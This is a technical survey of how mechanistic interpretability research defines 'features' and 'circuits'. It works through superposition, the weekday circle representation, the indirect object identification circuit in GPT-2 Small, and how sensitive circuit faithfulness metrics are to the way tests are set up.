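A definition can be so strict that few studies meet it. One that excluded induction heads would leave out one of the field's best-known results. Google DeepMind says it dislikes overly restrictive definitions unless there is a good reason for them. It also reports finding that methods using a model's internals are not inherently more rigorous than other methods. If that is right, researchers shouldn't treat the label "mechanistic interpretability" as a sign of quality.

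The argument for a loose definition is that it includes earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials and guides often begin their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who searches only for "mechanistic interpretability" could miss older research on probes, attention and neurons, including its warnings about weak evidence. Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, count a 1991 study by Jeffrey Elman as part of the field's history. Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to follow a small network's activations as it processed a sentence word by word. As they describe it, the study involved no intervention, so it would fail their second criterion.

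A narrow technical definition need not exclude all of the older literature. Some NLP researchers had used causal methods to study attention and neurons by 2019, and others were patching activations in 2020. The narrow cultural definition excludes these researchers, but their work meets the technical one at least as well as much of the newer community's work does.

Newcomers can therefore use a loose definition to decide what to read and a strict one to decide what a study has shown. Barez and colleagues do roughly this. Someone investigating how a model handles French would start with the probing literature from 2016 onwards, whether or not it was called mechanistic, and then check which of those studies also intervened on the model.

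## What counts as a "feature"

The main result of a mechanistic interpretability study is often that a model has a particular "feature". Researchers have used this word for neurons, directions, latents and properties of text, among other things, and the guides don't agree on a definition. Readers can therefore be unsure what a study found, even if it meets every definition of "mechanistic interpretability".

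### The definitions and their dates

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature. The broadest counts any function of the input. They thought this was too loose, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of features. A narrower definition includes only properties that people can understand, but this would exclude a chemical structure that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, might discover before chemists do. They preferred to define a feature as a property of the input that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing". They called this definition "slightly circular" and thought it was probably important not to settle on any definition too early.

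Three months later, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda defined a feature as "a property of an input to the model", or of some part of the input, such as one token. He called the idea "fuzzy and non-rigorous" and explained it mostly through examples, such as "this text is Python code" and "this part of the image contains a curve". He added that people normally mean a property that the model represents and that applies to many inputs, such as "this is a dog" rather than "this is one particular picture from the training data".

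Bereska and Gavves give two definitions of a feature in their 2024 review. Definition 1 describes features as "fundamental units of neural network representations" that cannot be decomposed into simpler independent factors. Definition 2, labeled an alternative, describes them as the things a network would ideally give one neuron each if it had enough neurons. They also hypothesize that features are directions in activation space. The next part of the review begins by saying that they have "defined" features as directions, so a reader could think the review gives three definitions.

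Naseem (2026) defines features as "directions in activation space corresponding to interpretable concepts". Barez and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a "geometric structure" in activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence or expression of a concept. The structure could be a direction, a curved surface or some other shape.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a February paper on causal inference in interpretability, list four ways that researchers in the field use the word:

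- an individual neuron
- a linear direction along which activations vary with some property
- a dictionary element, meaning one latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which they call the dominant current use
- a node in a circuit

They themselves use "feature" in a fifth way, to mean any subspace of a model's representation space (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent), whether or not people can interpret it.

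### In the input or in the model

Nanda's definition and all three from *Toy Models of Superposition* place features in the input. Under these definitions, a feature is a fact about the text or picture, and the model represents that fact. The definitions by Naseem, by Barez and colleagues, and by Joshi and colleagues place features inside the model.

The definition affects what it means for two models to share a feature. Suppose two models both detect French text, but each uses a different direction. They represent the same feature under Nanda's definition but different features under Naseem's, because a direction in one model's activation space is not a direction in the other's. Under Naseem's definition, a researcher would need a further argument to match the two. The claim that different models have the same features is therefore easier to support if features are properties of the input,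 as Nanda defines them.

The input-based definition doesn't easily cover information that the model itself produces. Bereska and Gavves argue that systems capable of abstract reasoning may develop features that don't simply reflect their input. In a similar example from Nanda, a model detects the last token of "Eiffel Tower" and looks up the fact that it is in Paris, even though the text may never mention Paris. The definition can be broadened to include the location, since a network with fixed weights computes every activation from its input. It would then also include an internal signal that the model is about to refuse a request, and would exclude very little.

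Some researchers locate features in the process that produced the data, rather than in the input or the model. Joshi and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability with causal representation learning, a neighbouring field that studies how to recover the hidden factors that produced a set of data. For a photograph, these might be the position of the lamp and the angle of the camera. Researchers in that field assume that the true factors exist and ask under what conditions a method can find them. Mechanistic interpretability researchers usually don't assume this, so a "feature" recovered in one field may not count as one in the other.

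### Whether people have to understand a feature

Naseem's definition requires an interpretable concept. Bereska and Gavves reject this requirement, as Elhage and colleagues did, and consider a definition that isn't centred on humans more "future-proof". Nanda reports that people often use "feature" and "interpretable feature" interchangeably, and says it is unclear whether a feature can be uninterpretable.

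Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a feature must be human-interpretable. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and say it may have no natural human description. In the next subsection, they say they use "feature" for any model representation that corresponds to a "human-interpretable concept", but the formal definition that follows refers only to a concept.

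The main problem with requiring features to be interpretable is that anything researchers failed to understand wouldn't count as a feature, so they couldn't study features to find out how much of a model people can understand. This matters for what Nanda calls enumerative safety, the ambitious idea that researchers might one day understand every feature in a model and check them all for undesirable behaviour such as deception. If features had to be interpretable, researchers could complete that check and still miss a dangerous part of the model that nobody can interpret.

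Without the requirement, it is harder to say when someone has found a feature. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace as a feature and treat its meaning as a separate question that needs further evidence. They also warn that a convincing description is weak evidence. Researchers often have a language model write an explanation of a latent, then score it by how well it predicts when the latent is active. These explanations can score highly even when the structure they describe is random.

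### Directions and circles

Naseem's definition also requires features to be linear. Elhage and colleagues treated linearity as a hypothesis that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. This makes the step from features to activations linear, but the features themselves are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input, since no simple weighted sum of pixels detects a dog. Elhage and colleagues expected linear representations to be common because networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which let a neuron in the next layer pick out a linear feature in a single step.

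A network could store information in other ways. Elhage and colleagues give a formula for packing two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into one number t:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z.

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, and Z is a whole number that sets how precisely t records x. If Z is 3, x is 0.5 and y is 0.4, then t is (1 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.467. Multiplying t by 3 gives 1.4. The whole part, 1, means x is in the middle third of its range, and the decimal part, 0.4, is y.

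So a function can recover y exactly from t, but t does not measure y. When y is 0.4, t can be 0.133, 0.467 or 0.8, depending on x. Nanda says that in the broad sense, a model represents a feature if some function can recover it from the activations. y would meet this criterion but not Naseem's, because no direction corresponds to y. Elhage and colleagues doubted that models use such schemes widely, since the schemes are probably hard to learn and take many neurons to decode.

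The best-known example of a feature that isn't a single direction is the circle that some models use to represent the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) extends the definition of a feature to more than one dimension and introduces a test that uses SAEs to find irreducible features. Applying the test to GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found circular representations of both the days of the week and the months. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions of modular addition, where the count wraps around, such as which day comes five days after Thursday. Their interventions showed that both models use the circles to answer these questions.

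An idealised version shows why one direction is not enough. Seven days spaced equally around a circle are about 51 degrees apart. Measuring each day along the direction of Wednesday gives the cosine of the angle between them:

| Day | Reading along the Wednesday direction |
|---|---|
| Wednesday | 1 |
| Tuesday, Thursday | 0.62 |
| Monday, Friday | −0.22 |
| Sunday, Saturday | −0.90 |

A cutoff at 0.8 would detect Wednesday, so each day has its own direction in a limited sense. But the reading along Wednesday's direction is the same for Tuesday and Thursday, and a model that adds days must distinguish them. Fixing a position on the circle takes two numbers.

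Steering has the same problem. Going forward three days means rotating by 154 degrees, so the vectors from Monday to Thursday and from Thursday to Sunday are also 154 degrees apart, or nearly opposite. No single vector, added to the activation, can move every starting day forward by three days.

Bereska and Gavves call the weekday result a "clear and convincing existence proof" of non-linear representations. But Elhage and colleagues had already pointed out that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. If the horizontal and vertical positions on the circle are two separate features, each has an ordinary direction. In the similar dispute over the Othello model, the model's representation of the board looked non-linear until Nanda described it in terms of the current player's pieces.

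Irreducibility is meant to settle this. As Bereska and Gavves describe it, Engels and colleagues count a feature as reducible if it separates into independent patterns that occur together, or if it is a mixture of patterns that never occur together. A point's two coordinates on the circle are not independent, because when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. Seven separate weekday features are harder to rule out, since a single word can't mean both Monday and Tuesday. But Engels and colleagues also found that the circles represent time as continuous, which counts against seven separate features because they would give no meaning to the points between days.

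One experiment in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) uses prompts that express different degrees of uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The main set has 6,720 prompts and covers all 21 pairs of days. For each prompt, the researchers recorded an activation in Llama-3.1-8B at the full stop and compared its angle on a fitted ring with the angles of the two days.

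An even mixture of two days might lie on the arc between them if the ring is one continuous feature, but it should lie on the straight line between them, inside the ring, if the model blends two separate representations. For neighbouring days the two positions are hard to tell apart, because the midpoint of the line is 90 per cent of the way from the centre to the ring. For days three apart the midpoint is only 22 per cent of the way, so those pairs make a much better test.

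Barez and colleagues leave the shape of a feature open and call the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Leaving the shape open makes for a better definition. If features are directions by definition, a result like the weekday circle can only show that the circle isn't a feature, and can't count against the hypothesis that features are directions.

### Evidence that the model uses it

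Only Barez and colleagues' definition explicitly requires a feature to affect behaviour. Nanda lists usefulness as a key property of features, but he describes it as mutual information between the feature and the correct output. Mutual information measures statistical association, so a feature could have it without the model ever using that feature.

Joshi and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. They use three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causality:

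| Level | What a researcher would ask | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal is readable from this layer |
| Intervention | Does replacing them change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal under the conditions tested |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked on that run |

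Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues say researchers often describe associations as if they were findings about interventions or counterfactuals. Saying that a model "has a refusal feature" can hide this mismatch, because the phrase could refer to any of the three levels.

A probe can read a property that the model doesn't use. As Joshi and colleagues recount, Hewitt and Liang found in 2019 that probes could learn to predict labels assigned to words at random, which suggests that a probe can succeed by memorising. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property doesn't correlate with that property's importance to the model's task. Naseem's definition would count a direction that the model ignores as a feature, as long as it corresponds to an interpretable concept, but Barez and colleagues' definition wouldn't.

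Requiring a causal effect can also lead researchers to reject a real feature, since suppressing one of two redundant copies may change nothing. The opposite mistake is to assume, after a successful intervention, that they have found the whole representation. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction for steering a model towards or away from refusal may be only one of several structures involved.

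### Four test cases

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 and the weekday circle are two useful tests of these definitions. A third comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the alterations to images exploit real patterns that people can't see but that help a classifier label images it wasn't trained on. Researchers call these patterns non-robust features because tiny changes to an image can reverse them.

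The last case is a latent that has no match in the new dictionary when a researcher retrains the SAE with a different random seed, the number that determines its starting weights. The language model and its activations stay the same. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failure modes of SAEs.

The table applies each definition to the four cases. Many of the answers are inferences from a definition's wording. The last three rows come from Joshi and colleagues' list of uses. The remaining use on that list, a linear direction, is close to Naseem's definition.

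| Definition | Curve-detecting neuron | Weekday circle | Non-robust feature | Latent that changes with the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any function of the input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable property of the input | Yes | Yes | No | Only if people can say what it detects |
| Would have its own neuron in a large enough network | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Property of the input (Nanda) | Yes | Yes, the day is the feature | Unsure | Only if the model represents what it detects |
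| Irreducible unit (Bereska and Gavves) | Probably | Yes | Possibly | Doubtful |
| Direction for an interpretable concept (Naseem) | Yes | Not as a whole | No | Yes, if people can interpret it |
| Predictive and causal structure (Barez and colleagues) | Yes, if interventions confirm it | Yes | Yes by the formal definition, no by the text before it | Only if it passes both tests |
| Any subspace (Joshi and colleagues) | Yes | The plane, but not the circle | Only if it has a subspace | Yes |
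| Neuron | Yes | No | Only if one neuron detects it | No |
| Dictionary element | Only if an SAE learns it | Not as one latent | Only if an SAE learns it | Yes, in the run that produced it |
| Circuit node | Yes, in a curve circuit | Yes, if a circuit treats it as one node | Only in a circuit that includes it | Only in a circuit that includes it |

The definitions agree best on the curve detector, one of the field's first examples of a feature. Elhage and colleagues used it to illustrate their preferred definition because curve detectors appear in a range of vision models above some minimum size.

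Even this case is complicated, because InceptionV1 has a separate neuron for each curve orientation, and orientation is circular, like the day of the week. If the whole weekday circle is one irreducible feature, one could argue that curve orientation is too, and that each neuron represents only part of it.

The definition based on larger networks gives no usable answer for the weekday circle. A larger model might give each day its own neuron, or it might keep the circle because a circle is convenient for adding days. Researchers would have to train such a model to find out.

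The unstable latent is the hardest case because there are at least two explanations for it. An SAE has a limited number of latents, so one run may find a real direction that another misses. Or the two runs may divide the same activations differently. One could learn a single latent for French text while the other learns one for French nouns and another for the rest of the French text, and both might reconstruct the activations equally well. So a latent that appears in only one run may still be meaningful. Finding it in both would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the model uses it.

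Joshi and colleagues describe this as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence can single out one answer. In their view, an SAE provides a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the training activations well, but this doesn't establish that the directions correspond to a unique set of concepts. Calling every dictionary element a feature hides the problem, since retraining the SAE with a new seed would then give the same model a new set of features. It also makes the number of features depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

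### Counting features

Superposition is the claim that a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. In the toy experiments, Elhage and colleagues knew the number of features because they had created them. In a real model, that number depends on how "feature" is defined.

Suppose a two-dimensional space stores two independent facts about a text on perpendicular axes. The first coordinate is 1 if the text is French and 0 if it isn't, and the second does the same for whether it is about food. Neither fact interferes with the other.

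Bereska and Gavves's Definition 1 gives two features in two dimensions, so there is no superposition. On Naseem's definition, the diagonal direction (1, 1) could also count. Adding the two coordinates gives 2 for French text about food and at most 1 for everything else, so this direction corresponds to an interpretable concept. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first picks out French text that isn't about food, which makes (1, −1) a fourth feature. Four features in two dimensions is superposition, although the activations are the same. If any function of the input counts, there are at least 14 features, because two yes-or-no properties can be combined into 14 different ones, leaving out "always yes" and "always no".

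A formal test for superposition doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone has to decide which features to include before using it. Elhage and colleagues say that a linear representation is in superposition if the matrix WᵀW has no inverse, where each column of W is the direction of one feature. WᵀW has an inverse when the columns are only the French and food directions, but not when all four directions are included.

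The two diagonal directions would not count as features under Elhage and colleagues' remark that "cat plus car" is a mixture, or under a requirement that features be independent. They might count under Barez and colleagues' definition, because "French text about food" is a concept, activations along the diagonal predict it, and a model could respond to it in a distinctive way.

The definition based on larger networks has a different problem, which is that it makes testing the superposition hypothesis circular. Bereska and Gavves suggest that superposition lets a network simulate a larger one in which each neuron represents a single concept, and then define features as what those neurons would represent. The superposition hypothesis says that the smaller network represents more features than it has neurons, so a researcher testing it needs to count those features. But to count them using this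 definition, the researcher has to assume that the network is a compressed version of a larger one, which is what the hypothesis was supposed to establish.

The definition also makes it hard to decide when a neuron is "dedicated". If a dedicated neuron is one that responds to only one feature, researchers need to know what a feature is before they can apply the definition. This may be part of what Elhage and colleagues meant by "slightly circular", although they didn't explain the phrase.

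They did discuss another limit in a footnote. They expected that any particular feature would get its own neuron in a large enough network, provided that some features matter more than others. But they also thought that networks of any size could keep a large fraction of their features in superposition, so there may be no network in which every feature has its own neuron. They concluded that the definition helps to show that curve detectors are features, but doesn't help to identify features that researchers have seen only in superposition, which are the ones a researcher would need to count.

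Superposition may still be true, and the larger-network picture may still be useful, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Finding many interpretable latents with an SAE isn't enough because, as Barez and colleagues note, such methods can recover interpretable features even when there is no superposition. The toy experiments avoid the circularity, but only for networks whose features were fixed in advance.

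### Neurons or dimensions

The guides also disagree about what to compare the number of features with. Nanda defines superposition as having more features than dimensions, as do Barez and colleagues. Bereska and Gavves define it as having more features than neurons, as does Naseem. Elhage and colleagues use both versions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They introduce superposition in terms of dimensions, later describe the rough idea in terms of neurons, and then say that superposition "simply means that there are more features than dimensions".

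Inside an MLP layer, just after the non-linear function, the two versions are equivalent because each dimension is a neuron. They differ in the residual stream, which has no neurons in the strict sense. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each of its MLP layers has 3,072 neurons. If the stream represented 2,000 features, this would be superposition under the version that counts dimensions, but not under the version that counts neurons, taking those to be the neurons in a single MLP layer. If "neurons" meant only neurons in the residual stream itself, there would be none, so even one feature would count as superposition.

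*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) describes the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* as representing more features than they have neurons. Six of its eight authors had also worked on the earlier paper. But the basic toy network compresses its features into a space with no non-linear function, so the dimensions of that space aren't strictly neurons. The only ReLU is at the output, which has one unit for each feature, so strictly speaking the network has as many neurons as features.

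Bereska and Gavves are probably using "neuron" loosely. When they introduce the term, they call the coordinates of any representation neurons, but then say the name is meaningful only where the architecture makes those coordinates special. If we read "neurons" as "dimensions" in their version of the hypothesis, the claim works for both MLP layers and the residual stream.

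## What counts as a "circuit"

The disagreements about features also affect circuits, because the field's first definition builds circuits out of features. In *Zoom In* (March 2020), Olah and colleagues wrote that features "are connected by weights, forming circuits". Many later researchers avoid the problem by defining circuits in terms of the model's own parts, such as attention heads, but they disagree about what those parts must do to count as a circuit.

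### From weights to subgraphs

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021), Elhage and colleagues used the word for something much smaller. They described two circuits in each attention head. The query-key (QK) circuit controls where the head attends, and the output-value (OV) circuit controls what it writes. Both are products of weight matrices.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are parts such as neurons and attention heads, and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subgraph "responsible for some behavior". Wang and colleagues note that this is coarser than the 2020 definition, whose nodes are features. They call the QK and OV products "matrices" and use "circuit" for the 26 heads that complete the sentence about John and Mary. Under the 2021 usage, those heads would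 contain 52 circuits, because each head has one QK circuit and one OV circuit.

In December 2022, Nanda defined a circuit as the weights and non-linearities that a model uses to compute a set of later features from earlier ones. He called the term "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined". His intuitive version requires the computation to be understandable and both sets of features to be interpretable. Ideally, the steps in between are interpretable too.

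Most newer definitions describe a circuit as a subgraph. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the subgraph contain a path from an input to an output. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) requires the subgraph to be "sufficient to produce a target behavior". Naseem defines circuits as subgraphs that implement specific algorithmic functions and adds that circuit analysis looks for "minimal subnetworks". Barez and colleagues allow the nodes to be components or features, as long as they jointly contribute to a computation or behaviour.

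| Definition | What a circuit consists of | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues, 2020 | Features and the weights between them | Connect features |
| Elhage and colleagues, 2021 | A product of weight matrices in one head | Determine where the head attends or what it writes |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Components and their connections | Be responsible for a behaviour |
| Nanda, 2022 | Weights and non-linearities | Compute later features from earlier ones in an understandable way |
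| Méloux and colleagues, 2025 | Neurons and their connections | Link an input to an output |
| Kong and colleagues, 2026 | Heads, MLP layers and their connections | Be enough to produce a behaviour |
| Naseem, 2026 | Part of the network's graph | Implement a function, ideally with nothing to spare |
| Barez and colleagues, 2026 | Components or features, and the flow of information between them | Contribute jointly to a behaviour |

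### How GPT-2 Small picks the right name

The circuit researchers have studied most performs a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any name that occurs twice, and give the one left.

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences. The average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

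To find the circuit, they started at the output and worked backwards. They first looked for heads that directly affect the final scores, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. At each step they used path patching. They took one head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names and passed it only along the direct routes to the component they were studying, so that any influence through other heads didn't count. They sorted the 26 heads into seven classes:

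| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Find the first "John" from the second and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Find the same position by using the previous token heads' records |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
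| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Help to produce the name if the name movers stop working |

The evidence for the S-inhibition heads is especially good because it includes correct predictions of which way the answer would change, which is much harder than showing that a head matters. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads pass on information about which name to avoid and which position to avoid. They tested this by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the name information lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position information lowered it to −0.99. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16, so the logits now favored "John" almost as strongly as they had favored "Mary".

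The size of the circuit depends partly on how one counts. Its 26 heads are about 18 per cent of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. But Wang and colleagues include each head only at the token position where it has its role in the circuit, which makes the circuit 1.1 per cent of all combinations of head and position. They also chose the eight backup heads by including those with an effect of more than 2 per cent, a cutoff they call arbitrary. A different cutoff would have changed the number of heads, though they found that the exact choice made little difference to how the circuit behaved.

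### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that had three unrelated names. The average keeps what these sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next, and removes what varies, such as which name. The MLP layers ran as usual.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the full model. Writing F for the average logit difference, M for the model and C for the circuit, they measured

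|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46.

This is 13 per cent of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate groups of heads that can each do the whole task. Each group is faithful by itself, but an account that mentions only one of them is wrong about how the model works. Something similar happened in GPT-2 Small, where switching off all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent because the backup heads took over.

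Completeness is meant to catch this. The researcher removes the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the full model, and compares what is left:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

The result should be small for every possible K. In the two-group example, removing the group the researcher found leaves an empty circuit, which fails, while the model still succeeds. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. The results were small when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the worst case by adding heads to K one by one, they found results of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, but they couldn't say what was missing. The sets that produced these large results mixed heads from several classes.

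Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. Removing one head at a time isn't a fair test, because a head with a working backup would seem useless. For each head v, the researchers instead looked for a set K of other heads whose removal makes v matter:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|.

When all three duplicate token heads were removed, for instance, the circuit's logit difference was 0.60. Restoring one of them raised it to 1.90, so the restored head clearly contributes. The weakest backup head raised the difference only from 0.41 to 0.45. Every head met the low threshold of changing the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value.

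A good faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit from 13 of the full circuit's heads, leaving out the backup and negative heads among others. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, where 0 is a perfect match, so by that measure it was at least as good as the full circuit. It did worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. In the worst-case search, the two circuits did about equally badly.

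An incomplete circuit can still lead to correct predictions. This one relies on detecting the repeated name, so repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the text, and GPT-2 Small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding an extra "John" instead gave 0.4 per cent, so the longer text didn't cause the errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

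### Curves and single prompts

Nanda calls the indirect object circuit "end-to-end" because it runs from the model's input to its output. Curve circuits in InceptionV1, among the field's earliest examples, instead end partway through the model, at neurons that detect curves at particular angles. Later layers use those neurons for many purposes.

Curve circuits fit the definitions by Nanda, Olah and colleagues, and Barez and colleagues, but not the one by Kong and colleagues, which requires a path to the final scores. They fit the definition by Méloux and colleagues only if the researcher treats the curve neuron as the output of a shorter network. The researcher would also have to measure faithfulness by comparing the neuron's activation instead of the model's answers, because no single answer shows whether the model has detected a curve.

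Definitions of a circuit also differ in how many inputs it has to explain. Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of research, using names from earlier work by Wu and Barez. In one, capability circuit discovery, researchers look for a minimal set of components that is sufficient for a general ability. They define the ability by a dataset of prompts, and the circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. The indirect object circuit is an example.

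In query-level circuit discovery, researchers explain a model's decision on one prompt. They usually split MLP outputs into latents with a sparse autoencoder or a cross-layer transcoder, then draw an attribution graph for that prompt.

A capability circuit can match the model on average but fail on many individual sentences. A graph for one sentence about Mary and John could be accurate and still show little about how the model handles other names, so a researcher who wants to make a general claim from such graphs has to trace many prompts and check which parts recur.

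Neither kind of circuit explains long answers well. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods find the graph behind a single token, and that it is still difficult to summarise the computation behind a behaviour that spans many tokens.

### Minimal, sufficient or understandable

If a circuit only had to be sufficient, the whole model would be a circuit for everything it does, so researchers usually want a circuit to be small too. But "minimal" can mean two things. In the example with two groups of heads, the smallest subnetwork that does the task contains only one group, and Naseem's phrase "minimal subnetworks" suggests stopping there. In the sense Wang and colleagues use, a circuit with both groups is also minimal, because each head matters once the other group is removed.

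The negative name movers raise the same issue. They lower the score of the correct name, so the smallest circuit that does the task would leave them out, but an accurate description of what the model does has to include them. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads may make the model's prediction less confident, which would reduce the loss when it is wrong.

The claim that the 26 heads are sufficient also needs qualifying, because they recover 87 per cent of the logit difference only while the MLP layers keep running. When Wang and colleagues switched off every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name. "The circuit" therefore leaves out parts of the model that the behaviour depends on.

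Nanda states most clearly that a circuit must be understandable. Wang and colleagues describe circuit analysis in their introduction as finding a "human-understandable" subgraph, but their definition omits this condition.

Automated methods make the condition more important, because they can produce a subgraph that nobody has interpreted. Kong and colleagues compared ordinary language models with versions that other researchers had retrained to fill in masked words. For each model and task, they scored every edge by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 1,000. They warn that these subgraphs are not complete or minimal circuits, and they don't assume that 1,000 is the right number. By their own definition, the subgraphs might not be circuits at all, although Kong and colleagues sometimes use that word for them. They are right to include the warning, but a newcomer who looked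 only at the diagrams could easily miss it.

### The test affects the score

The 87 per cent result for the indirect object circuit sounds like a fact about GPT-2 Small. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that it also depends on how researchers run the test. They list six choices that anyone testing a circuit has to make:

- how finely to divide the model, for instance into layers, heads or neurons
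- whether to change a component's output everywhere, along one connection, or along one whole path
- what to replace it with, such as zero, an average, random noise or a value from another prompt
- whether to do this at every token or only at some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that each used a different combination.

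Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect object circuit. Changing individual connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than using averages, although the difference was statistically significant only when they changed whole heads. Making the replacements at every token also lowered the scores. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent or below 0.

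The most worrying result came from changing individual connections at specific tokens. Miller and colleagues consider this method the closest match to the original hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections and token positions. The median score was well over 100 per cent, so the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did. The aim is to match the model, so a higher score isn't better.

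A circuit's score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing one average by the other gives 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

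Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of per cent. These outliers may arise partly because the full model sometimes gives the names almost equal probabilities, so calculating the score means dividing by a number close to zero. Still, Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They found similar problems with two other published circuits.

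There may be no single true circuit that some tests are simply better at finding. Miller and colleagues checked this with tiny transformers compiled from known programs rather than trained. One of these transformers computes, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A connection from its input to an attention head carries only information about token positions, which the program uses and which is the same for every text.

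Although the program is fully known, which circuit is correct depends on the test. Replacing the activation on that connection with one from another text changes nothing, so by that test the connection isn't part of the circuit. But if the researcher replaces the activation with zero, the model loses track of position and fails, which would make the connection part of the circuit.

This affected an earlier evaluation of automated methods. Conmy and colleagues tested three methods that find circuits by swapping in activations from other inputs, but compared the results with circuits defined by setting activations to zero. None of the methods fully recovered those circuits. Miller and colleagues later defined the correct circuits by swapping as well, and adapted two of the methods to work on individual connections. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly.

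Choosing a test means choosing which task to explain. Setting activations to zero tests whether the indirect object circuit can determine both that a name should come next and which name. Replacing them with averages tests only the choice of name. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that the best circuit for a set of prompts can't be defined without specifying the test.

Their results weaken the 87 per cent figure more than they weaken the account of what individual heads do. For instance, the experiment that reversed the S-inhibition heads' information didn't involve switching off everything outside the circuit.

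### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even when the test is fixed in advance, more than one circuit can pass it. Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every subgraph. Their main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and ran what was left. 85 of the remaining subgraphs gave the right answer on all the test data.

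Next, they tried to explain each of these 85 circuits as a set of logic gates. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates, including:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The formulas always give the same answer, but they use different intermediate results. The researchers worked through each circuit layer by layer and listed every gate that was consistent with each neuron's activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

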